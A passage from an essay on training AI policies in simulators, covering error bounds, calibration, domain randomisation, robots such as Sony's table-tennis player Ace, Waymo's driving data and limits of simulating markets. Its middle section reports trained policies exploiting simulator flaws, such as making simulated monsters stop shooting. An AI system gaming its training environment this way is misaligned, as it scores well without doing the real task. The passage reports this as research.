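The second term divides by (1 − g) twice because the simulator can diverge from the real world at any step, and each divergence can affect all later rewards. An error about a reward affects only the step where it occurs, so the first term grows more slowly.

Suppose the rewards are exactly right and e is 0.001. With g at 0.99, the second term is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01², or 9.9 out of a possible 100. With g at 0.999, it is 999 out of a possible 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing. At ten steps a second, as in the Tartu driving simulator, a g of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 10 seconds ahead, and a g of 0.999 to about 100 seconds.

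The second result is partly an artefact of the formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds a fresh error of e at every step, so after 2,000 steps it has counted 200% of the probability as wrong. In fact, at least (1 − e)ᵗ of the probability still agrees after t steps, which is 37% after 1,000 steps. Using this, they prove a better bound:

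|V̂ − V| ≤ 1/(1 − g) − (1 − r)/(1 − g(1 − e))

For the same two cases, the new bound is about 9 out of 100 and 500 out of 1,000, and no smaller bound holds in every case.

A developer usually wants to know how much worse the policy that looks best in the simulator will do in reality than the policy that really is best. For this comparison the bound doubles, because the simulator may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the chosen one. It becomes about 18 out of 100 for the shorter task and 999.5 out of 1,000 for the longer one, which is almost no guarantee. To keep the bound at the same share of the total, a task ten times as long needs a simulator about ten times as accurate at each step.

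These figures are worst cases. In Lobel and Parr's example, a system earns 1 at every step until an error leaves it earning nothing from then on. Many real errors do much less damage, because feedback lets the policy correct them. If the policy loses ten steps' reward to each error before it recovers, then with g at 0.999 and e at 0.001, about one such error occurs and the policy loses about 10 out of 1,000. Long tasks are therefore a serious problem mainly when errors are hard to undo, as when a company goes bankrupt.

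The measure e can also be too high when the simulator is only slightly wrong. If a simulated puck stops a millimetre from where the real one would, and the two positions count as different situations, the error for that step is 1, the largest possible.

### Why training seeks out the errors

The lemma applies to any policy, but training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator, and some policies score well because the simulator overestimates their performance. Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn 50 in the world, and the simulator's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The policy with the highest estimate will score about 66 in the simulator but still earn 50 in the world. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias and warn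 that the resulting behaviour could damage a robot. Their algorithm estimates the bias to decide when to stop training.

Reinforcement learning can make the bias worse than random selection would, because it keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever earns more simulated reward. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict a computer game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then trained a policy entirely inside the network's predictions. According to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, the policy learned to move in ways that sometimes kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all, though these movements had no such effect in the actual game.

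Ha and Schmidhuber also varied how random the simulator was. With very little randomness, the monsters never shot, whatever the policy did. Policies trained there usually got a perfect 2,100 in the simulator but scored lower in the actual game than random moves, which averaged 210. Adding randomness made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn.

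Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the policy visiting situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. Hand-written physics simulators can have the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim, but they exploited a method of calculating motion that worked well only for typical movements.

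### Measuring the world to correct the simulator

One remedy is calibration, which means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. Suppose a robot sets a puck moving at 1 metre per second and the puck slides 25 centimetres before it stops. The friction coefficient is then 1² / (2 × 9.8 × 0.25), or about 0.2, so the builder uses that value in the simulator.

With many unknown properties and noisy measurements, a computer has to search for the settings that best explain the data. It can also fit a range of plausible settings instead of a single value. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method with four steps:

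1. Record situations, actions and results from the real system.
2. Take a candidate range of simulator settings, and calculate the average probability that simulators drawn from it give to each recorded result.
3. Adjust the range to make the recorded results as probable as possible.
4. Train the policy in simulators drawn from the fitted range.

With enough data, the range of possible simulator settings provably narrows to the true ones if some settings make the simulator match the real system exactly and the data can distinguish them from the others. Recordings of gentle driving, for example, would contain little information about how well the tyres grip in a sharp bend.

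Some developers address simulator errors by running the new policy in the real world, refitting the simulator to the results and training again. The fresh data come from situations the policy actually reaches. But repeated real trials can be dangerous when the policy isn't yet reliable.

A simulator that predicts more accurately doesn't always produce better policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) made 18 copies of a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot, and trained each a little further on data from a separate physics program that stood in for the world. All 18 predicted the physics program's behavior better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet for 13 of the copies, most of the policies trained in them couldn't walk properly, although policies trained in the original could.

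Singh measured these prediction errors along recorded movements, but a policy makes other movements during training. Taking a policy that already walked well and running it in each simulator predicted much better which simulators would produce good policies, though a team building its first simulator may not have such a policy. The study is small. It covers one robot, only in simulation, and all the copies came from one original.

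### Randomisation and memory

Calibration always leaves some uncertainty, and properties such as friction can change from one day to the next. Domain randomisation gives such properties new random values at the start of each practice run, so the policy trains on a range of possibilities. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to appearances by training a network on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network could then locate real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

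When different worlds call for different actions, randomisation alone may only teach a compromise. Suppose a table is either slippery, so that only a gentle push puts the puck on its target, or rough, so that only a hard push does. If the two tables are equally likely, a policy without memory can average no more than 50 successes in 100 pushes. A policy with memory can try a gentle push, see where the puck stops and use the right push from then on, so it misses at most once. It can learn this strategy without anyone programming it, because more successes earn more reward in training.

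OpenAI's hockey puck experiment fits this account. Networks without memory failed at the task, while networks with memory could use earlier events to work out how the puck and robot behaved. Randomising that behaviour made training about three times slower.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that this approach can succeed without any training in the world, under three main assumptions:

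- One of the simulators matches the world exactly, although the policy isn't told which.
- The system can get from any situation to any other in a limited number of steps on average, so no mistake is permanent.
- Training finds the policy with memory that earns the most on average across all the simulators.

Suppose a policy is trained on a set of simulators for a task with H steps. Its loss is the reward the best possible policy would get in the real world minus the reward the trained policy gets there, and it can't exceed H. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows no faster than about the cube of log H. If some simulators are nearly alike, it grows no faster than roughly √H, so making the task 100 times as long raises the limit on total loss only about tenfold and cuts the limit on loss per step to about a tenth. These limits are much tighter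 than the simulation lemma's because a policy that can recover from its mistakes has to identify only once which simulator matches the world.

The proof compares the trained policy with a simple policy that first tests which world it is in and then acts accordingly. If the simple policy loses at most C in each of the M simulators, the trained policy's average loss is also at most C, because training picks the policy with the lowest average loss. The trained policy's losses across the simulators therefore add up to at most M × C. Since none of these losses can be negative, its loss in the simulator that matches the real world is also at most M × C.

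The theorem helps explain why randomisation can work, but its guarantee is too weak in practice to certify a particular robot. The √H limit also contains a factor of M^1.5, so with 100 simulators it is useful only for tasks of more than a million steps, even ignoring the other factors. When a property can take any value in a range, the proof also needs to assume that similar simulators give the policy similar results. The limit is then divided by the chance that a randomly drawn simulator is close to the real world. If OpenAI had an independent, even chance of being close on each of its 95 properties, the chance of being close on all of them would be about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸.

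If some mistakes can't be reversed, the loss can grow in proportion to H. In the puck example, if the first push knocked the puck off the table for good, all the remaining reward would be lost.

A high average reward also doesn't ensure safety. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to the real world, yet the policy that randomisation selects still breaks a safety limit there. The policy takes the action with the higher reward, and a tiny mismatch between simulator and world is enough to push that action over the limit.

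### Mixing real and simulated data

Developers can also train on both kinds of data at once. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position by imitating demonstrations. A mixing ratio, α, sets the probability that each training example comes from the real demonstrations instead of the simulated ones. Training then reduces

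α × (error on real data) + (1 − α) × (error on simulated data)

They tried several values of α, with 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations. The table gives successes in 20 real attempts.

| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |

Trained on 150 real demonstrations and no simulated data, the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts. In further tests, adding simulated data eventually stopped helping unless the researchers also added real data.

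The best policies learned to tell simulation from reality, which helped because the right push differed slightly between the two. When the simulated images matched the target images perfectly, performance fell because the policy could no longer distinguish which physics applied. The policies imitated demonstrations instead of practising, so the experiment shows that a little real data can make simulated data much more useful, but not that the mixture can make a policy better than its demonstrators.

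A system may be able to learn what to try in the real world from a simulator that is too inaccurate to produce a finished policy. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, in a restricted class of problems, learning to explore in simulation can greatly reduce the real experience a system needs, even when a policy transferred directly from the simulator would fail.

### Factors missing from every simulator

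Suppose the table with the puck also tilts slightly, and no version of the simulator includes a tilt. Calibration will find the friction that best fits the recorded slides, but a puck pushed downhill will still go further than the simulator predicts. Drawing friction from a wider range doesn't add a tilt. A policy with memory will adapt to the training table most like the real one, but none of the training tables tilts. The proofs about calibration and randomisation no longer apply, because they assume that some version of the simulator matches the world. Real data would help if the table was tilted during recording, but not if it tilts only when someone leans on it and nobody did so then.

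Randomisation sometimes accidentally prepares a policy for a factor the simulator leaves out. A builder who adds a random sideways force to each run, perhaps to represent a draught, will also prepare the policy for a tilt. This works only if the missing factor has a similar effect to something the builder has already varied.

If a simulator's training data lacks an event such as a fall, policies trained in that simulator may not learn to avoid it. Singh trained some simulators from scratch on 200 seconds of recorded walking in which his robot never fell. When he trained policies inside these simulators, the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of runs. With the same policies, the robot fell in all 80 runs in the physics program.

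People can deliberately add an effect only if someone has noticed it. A builder could add falls to the data because robots are known to fall, and the Tartu researchers could add friction because cars are known to skid. If an effect is still unknown, such as an undiscovered way for a rocket to fail, a policy might first encounter it in the real world.

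## Physical skills: robots trained in simulation

Robotics is a good test of how much a simulator's errors matter, because engineers can train a policy in simulation, run it on a real robot and count how often it succeeds. Between 2019 and 2026, robots trained this way went from often dropping a Rubik's Cube to beating professional table tennis players. They have improved more slowly at everyday tasks such as picking things up and putting them away.

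### A Rubik's Cube and a racing drone

In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to solve a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube. The network practised entirely in simulation, and the training software made the simulated cube and hand more varied whenever it performed well. Over several months, the network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

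The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the most any scramble needs. Each figure comes from only ten attempts. A 20% success rate over 26 turns works out at about 94% per turn, so the hand was fairly reliable, but dropping the cube ended the attempt. By 2021 OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, said a lack of data had held the work back, which suggests he didn't expect more years of simulated practice to make up for it.

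Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, was the first robot to beat human champions at a physical sport. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its 25 races against three champion pilots on an indoor course with seven gates. Swift won 15. It lost four by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower.

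The researchers trained Swift's first policy in a simulator, then flew it on the real course while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. They compared these recordings with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own sensor readings, and fitted models to the differences. They then added those models to the simulator and trained the policy further there. Swift did all its learning in simulation, but its further training relied on data from real flights on the same course.

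In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former world champions, on a course its builders had not set up for their own experiment. It too had learned to fly through reinforcement learning in simulation.

### How Ace learned table tennis

Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make the robot miss. Sony's research subsidiary Sony AI built Ace, a robot arm with eight joints, which Peter Dürr and colleagues described in *Nature* in April 2026. Earlier table tennis robots mostly played beginners or amateurs, often with equipment that limited speed and spin, as Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) points out. Ace competes against elite and professional players under ordinary competition rules.

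Nine high-speed cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and software combines their views to find its position to within millimetres. Three more sensors measure the ball's spin. Each follows the ball with moving mirrors and a telephoto lens, and records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The software calculates the spin up to 700 times a second from the movement of the logo printed on the ball.

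Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the table tennis robot's total delay between seeing and acting at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 milliseconds for elite human players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during a human's, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. A human therefore has to guess where a fast ball will go by watching the opponent's stance and swing, while Ace can usually wait until the ball is on its way.

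The policy learned its strokes through reinforcement learning in a simulator. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* explains that the simulated practice starts from moments in recorded human games. A recorded shot can supply the position, speed and spin of an incoming ball, and the simulator calculates what happens when the robot swings at it. The policy therefore practises against real human shots without needing a simulated human player. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, adds that the training included millions of virtual rallies and self-play.

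During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. Ace's policy receives only the imperfect measurements it would get on a real court, but its critic receives the exact state of the simulated ball. Suppose one swing returns a ball with topspin but puts a ball with backspin into the net. If the critic couldn't distinguish the two balls, it would give the swing a middling rating both times. Because it receives the exact spin, it rates the swing high for the first ball and low for the second, which trains the policy to use whatever differences appear in its own noisy measurements. The real robot doesn't need the critic, so it can play a match without perfect information. Dürr doubted that the method would work on a physical robot until he saw the results.

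A separate part of the system chooses what kind of shot to play, and the policy carries it out. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says most of the reinforcement learning went into these physical skills, and that Ace's tactics within a rally and strategy over a match could still improve.

### What the real table contributed

Sony AI quotes the Nature paper's statement that the policy transfers to the robot "without additional fine-tuning on the real system". Real rallies never directly changed the network's weights, but they did change much of what it learned from.

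For example, the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots. The engineers noticed this only when stronger opponents started hitting harder smashes, which dropped later than predicted. Without spin, a ball hit level at 20 metres a second from 35 centimetres above the table's surface travels about 4.2 metres before it lands. If the real air resistance is 10% lower than simulated, the ball goes about 9 centimetres further, enough to miss the table when the robot aims near the edge. Dürr describes the same problem with Ace's own shots, some of which land on the table in simulation but fly too far in reality.

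Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the team then used data from competitive matches to correct its models of how the ball flies, bounces off the table and contacts the racket. The team also added shots from those matches to the set used to start simulated rallies. Sony AI writes that Ace "must progressively play stronger players in the real world" to gather experience of how they play.

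Ace's serves depended more directly on tests with the real robot. A search program looks for serves with high speed and spin in simulation, and the team tries them on the robot and discards those that fail. At first the search assumed that the robot would toss the ball the same way every time. The engineers knew the toss could vary, and when they used domain randomisation to vary it in simulation, far fewer serves failed in reality.

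Ace's policy was trained only in simulation, but the project as a whole also relied on practice at the table, which engineers used to adjust the system. This fits the narrower version of the claim that advanced skills need real-world practice, which is that a system needs real experience of whatever its simulator gets wrong. Nobody could have listed all the simulator's errors beforehand, because some appeared only once Ace reached a higher level of play.

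### Results against elite and professional players

The Nature paper covers matches from April 2025. Ace played five elite players, who each had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, and two professionals from the Japanese league. It won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals. It won seven of 13 individual games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*.

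In December 2025, Ace played two elite players and two professionals it had not played before. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace beat both elite players and one of the professionals. From February to April 2026, it played eight professionals it had not faced before, all with a current or recent world ranking.

| Date (2026) | Opponent | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Ace's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
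| 17 February | Nagao | 195 (women) | No | 100% |
| 26 February | Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 75% |
| 4 March | Ono | 296 (men) | No | 0% |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 100% |
| 18 March | Okano | 179 (men) | No | 100% |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13 (women) | Yes | 100% |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | Yes | 33% |
| 25 March | Igarashi | 211 (men) | Yes | 50% |
| 21 April | Hirano | 5 (women) | Yes | 100% |

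These later results come from Sony's own report rather than a peer-reviewed paper, and each percentage is based on a few short matches. They still show a large improvement within a year. Miu Hirano and Miyuu Kihara were both among the world's top 35 women when they lost.

Ace did much worse against men. It never beat Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the eight, and it lost at least half its matches against two of the other three men. Hirano guessed that Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th among men. The first guess is plausible, but the second looks too high, since Ace lost to men whose best rankings were 99th, 211th and 296th. Hirano also thought that men with stronger serves and more power could break through its defence. Ace is therefore an expert player, but it isn't yet superhuman.

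Ace's opponents also had little time to look for weaknesses, which matters because a trained adversary thoroughly exposed KataGo's. In *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans*, Jacobs quotes Dürr as saying that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent, and that his team is still working on this. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten and lost to Ace, had already noticed that it returned complicated serves with similarly complicated spin and simple serves with balls that were easier to attack. On the other hand, Shiomi won a quarter of her matches in February and none when she returned in March. She is only one player, and the robot may have improved in between.

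Between the April 2025 matches and the 2026 matches, the team made both networks larger, replaced a collection of policies with a single one that could play nine kinds of shot, and added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive. They also fitted more powerful motors, took more than four kilograms off the robot and sped up its ball detection, so the improvement can't all be due to better practice in simulation.

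### Skill, reactions and cameras

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that Sony had "gone at the task mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques". He complains in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that a person with two eyes hardly stands a chance against cameras all around the court. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, replies in the same report that it would be easy to build a superhuman robot that simply hit the ball too fast for anyone to return. His team tried to keep the speed and reach of Sony's robot, Ace, close to a skilled athlete's, so that it would have to win by playing well.

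The way Ace wins points supports Spranger to some extent, because it evidently didn't overpower its opponents. In the April 2025 matches, human players won points mainly with fast topspin shots that were stronger than their average shot. Ace's winning shots were much like its average ones, SlashGear reports, and it won points with various kinds of spin. In 2026, it hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did but couldn't match their highest spin.

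But a robot can win without power if it reaches nearly every ball and rarely misses, and Ace's reaction time helps with both. Hirano said it made no mistakes in a steady rally and always seemed to be waiting where she hit the ball. A player who can wait until the ball has left the opponent's racket doesn't have to be good at reading the opponent, which is much of what human players spend years learning. Deceptive swings should also work less well against Ace, although Walia says professionals still exploited its limits with extreme or highly deceptive shots.

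Ace can react in 20 milliseconds, but it also needs the skill to angle its racket correctly against a spinning ball. It learned this skill in simulation, and it returned more than 75% of balls spinning up to about 70 times a second. Practice probably gave Ace expert strokes, and its sensors and reactions probably made up for weaker tactics. A good way to separate the effects of practice from those of sensors and reactions would be to delay Ace's measurements by 200 milliseconds, or leave it with two cameras at head height, and see how many points it still won.

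Billingsley's objection matters little to whether a machine can outperform people, because machines doing real work can have extra cameras too. It matters more for judging simulation. Ace's sensors reduce a rally to a few numbers describing the ball and the robot, so the simulator never had to produce realistic pictures. The table tennis robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 had similar help. They had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

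### Picking things up

A robot working in a kitchen has to recognise objects from its own camera images, without sensors tracking each one, and grip things whose weight, friction and stiffness are unknown. Many roboticists have assumed that learning to do this requires at least some data from real robots.

In March 2026, the Allen Institute for AI introduced MolmoBot, a robot control model trained without any data from real robots. Its researchers wrote software that generated varied simulated rooms and objects, then produced 1.8 million demonstrations of robots moving objects and opening things such as doors and drawers. They trained the model to imitate these demonstrations from simulated camera images. In four real settings, a robot arm running MolmoBot picked up objects and put them in the right place in 79.2% of attempts. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had trained on a large amount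 of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%.

This is strong evidence that simulated data can be enough for basic handling of unfamiliar objects. It is weaker evidence that simulated data are better than real data, since the two models also differed in design and in what their developers had trained them to do. MolmoBot also started from a model that had learned from real pictures and text, so only its robot data were simulated. Its 79.2% success rate is also far below human performance. At that rate, a robot that couldn't retry would move ten objects in a row without a failure only about 10% of the time.

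MolmoBot learned by imitating programs, so its success is weak evidence about whether a robot can outperform such programs by practicing in simulation. The programs could use the exact positions of the simulated objects, and a model that has to find the objects in an image will usually do somewhat worse.

Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects substitutes for real robot data to become a limit. In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), he compares them to the spork, which tries to be both a spoon and a fork and isn't very good as either. The substitutes include simulations, videos of people, and recordings of people using hand-held grippers. He argues that such data help only with behaviour that works on the real robot, can be represented in the substitute, and looks similar enough in both for the model to transfer it.

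Levine thinks this overlap shrinks as models become more powerful, because a stronger model is better at detecting differences between simulation and reality. Suppose simulated coffee always pours a little too slowly. A weak model may fail to detect this and learn a rough pouring motion that also works with real coffee. A stronger one may learn a tilt specific to coffee that looks simulated, which leaves it with no good rule for real coffee. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but that also hides useful details. He therefore wants real robot experience at the centre of training, with the substitutes as a supplement.

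One objection is that this is a tautology, because a substitute defined as unlike the data a robot will meet is obviously worse than real data. Developers need to know how much worse it is for the money. Simulated data can be far cheaper. In 2025 NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, said it had generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Poor data that cheap may be more useful than a few hundred excellent examples.

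The objection succeeds against the general claim that real data are better, but Levine's prediction about stronger models could turn out to be false, so it is not a tautology. If he is right, models trained only in simulation should gain less from growing larger than models trained on real robots do. MolmoBot's result is some evidence against him, because it combined a capable vision model with simulated images and still worked in real rooms, but one comparison can't establish a trend. Ace barely tests the prediction, because its policy had only about 4.5 million parameters in 2026 and received no images from which it could detect differences between simulation and reality.

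Distinguishing simulation from reality can even help a policy. It helped the policies that Wei and colleagues trained to push a T-shaped block, because some of their training data were real. Levine's problem is therefore most serious for a model trained without real data, which may detect that it has left the simulator but has never learned what to do differently.

A small amount of real data may help robots considerably. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm and a humanoid on both real and simulated data. They found that adding the simulated data improved performance on real tasks by 38% on average, even when the simulation looked noticeably different from the real scene. NVIDIA reported a similar gain of 40% from adding its synthetic demonstrations to real ones. These results favour using both kinds of data, but they don't show that simulation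 could replace real demonstrations.

### Which physical tasks suit simulation

Ace and the racing drones succeeded at tasks that are well suited to simulation for similar reasons. An attempt lasts seconds or minutes, so errors have little time to build up, and a bad attempt loses a point or a race. The physics is mostly the flight of a single rigid object. Engineers can describe that flight with a few equations and use measurements to correct them. The robot can also measure nearly everything that matters to the task.

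The Rubik's Cube was harder on the first two counts. Solving it took many turns in a row, and the outcome depended on how fingertips stick and slip, which is much more difficult to model than flight. Folding laundry or threading a cable is harder still, because cloth and cable have no fixed shape and are usually partly hidden. A robot may still learn much of these tasks in simulation, but the remaining errors will be larger and more difficult to find.

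Walking is a partial exception to the need for accurate physics. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-legged robot that was trained in a simulator with only hard ground and then crossed mud, snow and thick vegetation. It managed this because it detected when a step went wrong and corrected the next. Ace has a similar advantage when a ball clips the net. Sony AI treats its quick response to such balls as a sign that it generalises to events that are hard to simulate, but after the deflection the policy can respond to where the ball is now without knowing why it changed course.

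The human opponent is the least predictable part of table tennis, but affects the robot almost entirely through the ball. Nine numbers describe the ball's motion at any moment (three each for position, velocity and spin), so a recording of past shots can stand in for much of what an opponent might do. How a person drives a car or decides whether to buy something can't be described with so few numbers.

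## Simulating other people: traffic, customers and markets

A recording of past shots can stand in for a table tennis player because the robot only has to deal with the ball. A car in traffic has to deal with drivers who respond to what it does, and a shopkeeper has customers who haggle, walk out or ask for things the shop has never sold. Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI that nobody can build a realistic simulator of such a world without first collecting a lot of data from it. If he is right, an AI company that uses simulation still has to do the slow work of gathering real experience, because it needs that experience to build the simulator.

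### Why Lee thinks simulators need real data

Lee's main example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, the latter about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Waymo could make its simulator realistic because it could check the results against its records of real driving. Yet when Lee wrote, its cars still had trouble with unusual traffic patterns and with following directions from police officers and firefighters, and the driverless service stayed off freeways.

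Lee thinks many of the situations that still caused trouble are hard to simulate. Simulating a police officer directing traffic, he writes, requires simulating the officer's brain as well as his body, which is far beyond today's computers. Waymo therefore has to simplify, and its simulated people sometimes behave unlike real ones. This limits what its cars can learn from practicing among them.

A car responds to what a traffic officer does, so a simulator needs only to produce the right gestures at the right times, without modeling his neurons. Choosing those gestures is difficult because the officer also responds to the car. If it hesitates, he may wave harder, walk over or stop the other lane, and a recording of how he treated another driver can't show which he would do. The simulator needs a rule for his reaction to anything the car might do, including things no human driver does.

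Lee's other cases are harder still. Suppose Xi Jinping wanted an AI system to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. China could run digital war games, but it couldn't check them against practice invasions. It would also need to know where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons its allies have, how morale is holding up and whether the American public would support intervention. Spies could find out some of this without any practice, but they couldn't observe morale under attack before the attack happened. In February 2022 American officials knew a great deal about the Russian forces around Ukraine and still thought Kyiv might fall within days.

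Lee thinks simulating a rocket raises a similar problem to simulating people. To choose what to leave out, the builder has to know how rockets fail. An engineer who understood a failure well enough to put it in the simulator could usually prevent it in the prototype. If nobody has thought of a failure, nobody will have simulated it or designed against it. But engineers can also know about a risk and underestimate it. SpaceX's second Falcon 1 rocket failed to reach orbit in March 2007 after sloshing fuel made its upper stage swing out of control. The engineers knew about sloshing but had ranked ten other risks above it, so the flight mostly gave them a better idea of which risks to take seriously.

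Lee was responding to an argument about physics by Isaac King. In the comments at Understanding AI, a reader who appears to be King agreed that a superintelligent system would need external data for its simulations. He expected those simulations to be more accurate and efficient than human ones, and thought he and Lee differed mainly about how much, which is a much smaller disagreement than the one they started with.

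### What Waymo has done since

Some of Lee's evidence is now out of date. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They now drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that rate, Waymo drives 20 million miles in about five weeks, a distance that took it about twelve years when it started. In November 2025 it began taking passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

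Waymo's cars also crash much less than average human drivers. By the company's figures, they had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, where average human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo has been lucky, the true rate is probably at least 85% below the human one. Less serious crashes provide more data:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo |
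|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With only one vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

These are Waymo's own comparisons, and the human figures leave out freeways. Waymo's taxis also sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate when it independently examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

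Lee's view that Waymo's software did not seem to have achieved superhuman driving now looks too pessimistic on safety. The safety comparison is with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or half asleep, so it doesn't strictly establish that Waymo is safer than the best drivers. But to match Waymo, a group of careful drivers would need a serious crash rate about a twentieth of the average, and I know of no evidence that any group has one that low.

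His larger claim, that realistic simulation depends on real data, has held up better. Waymo's real mileage grew enormously while its cars improved, and nobody has published a test of the same software trained without its simulator or without its road data. We can therefore tell little from the improvement about how much the simulated miles contributed.

In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times, including after a software update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall. This fits Lee's account of the rocket rather than his account of the police officer, because a stopped bus with flashing lights isn't hard to simulate, yet the real buses exposed a failure that Waymo's testing had missed.

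Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests at once that some were left waiting in the road. Simulating one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem.

Newer simulators need less driving data from the situations they simulate. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive scenes from a huge amount of video. The Waymo model can produce camera images and laser-scanner readings for events the cars have hardly ever met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The data behind it are still real, but other people collected most of them for other purposes. That weakens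 Lee's conclusion that AI systems would have to gather data by driving physical cars on real streets. The model helps less with the police officer. Looking right is mostly enough for a simulated elephant, but a simulated officer has to react correctly to a driverless car, and little of the world's video shows that.

### Preferences that don't exist until people trade

Reed thinks markets pose a deeper problem for simulation than traffic does. The evidence that a product is good comes from millions of people revealing what they want by what they buy. He thinks no simulator, however intelligent, can generate this evidence, because it doesn't exist until someone offers the product. He calls this his most fundamental objection to simulation and also a speculative one.

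Reed describes the point as Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. In 1920 Mises argued that planners who abolished the market for machines and materials would have no prices for comparing ways of making things. In 1945 Hayek argued that much economic knowledge is scattered among people who each know about their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty. Reed's claim is stronger than Hayek's because someone could in principle collect the shipper's knowledge, but not a choice that a customer hasn't made yet.

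But people can often predict choices that nobody has made yet. Cafés, for example, buy roughly the right amount of milk for tomorrow's coffee orders. Reed's argument therefore holds only if existing data don't predict the missing choices well enough, which depends on how much the new situation differs from the old ones.

Suppose a shop has sold 100 mugs a week at $10 and 90 a week at $12. In one simulator, each extra dollar loses five sales, so sales at price p are 150 − 5p. In another, each 1% rise in price loses about 0.58% of sales, so sales are 100 × (p/10)^−0.58. Both fit the records, and at $11 they agree to within one mug. At $28, the first predicts 10 sales and $280 in revenue, while the second predicts about 55 sales and over $1,500. A system practising in the second simulator would learn to charge as much as it could. The shop could discover this error by selling mugs at $28 for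 a week, but not from its existing records.
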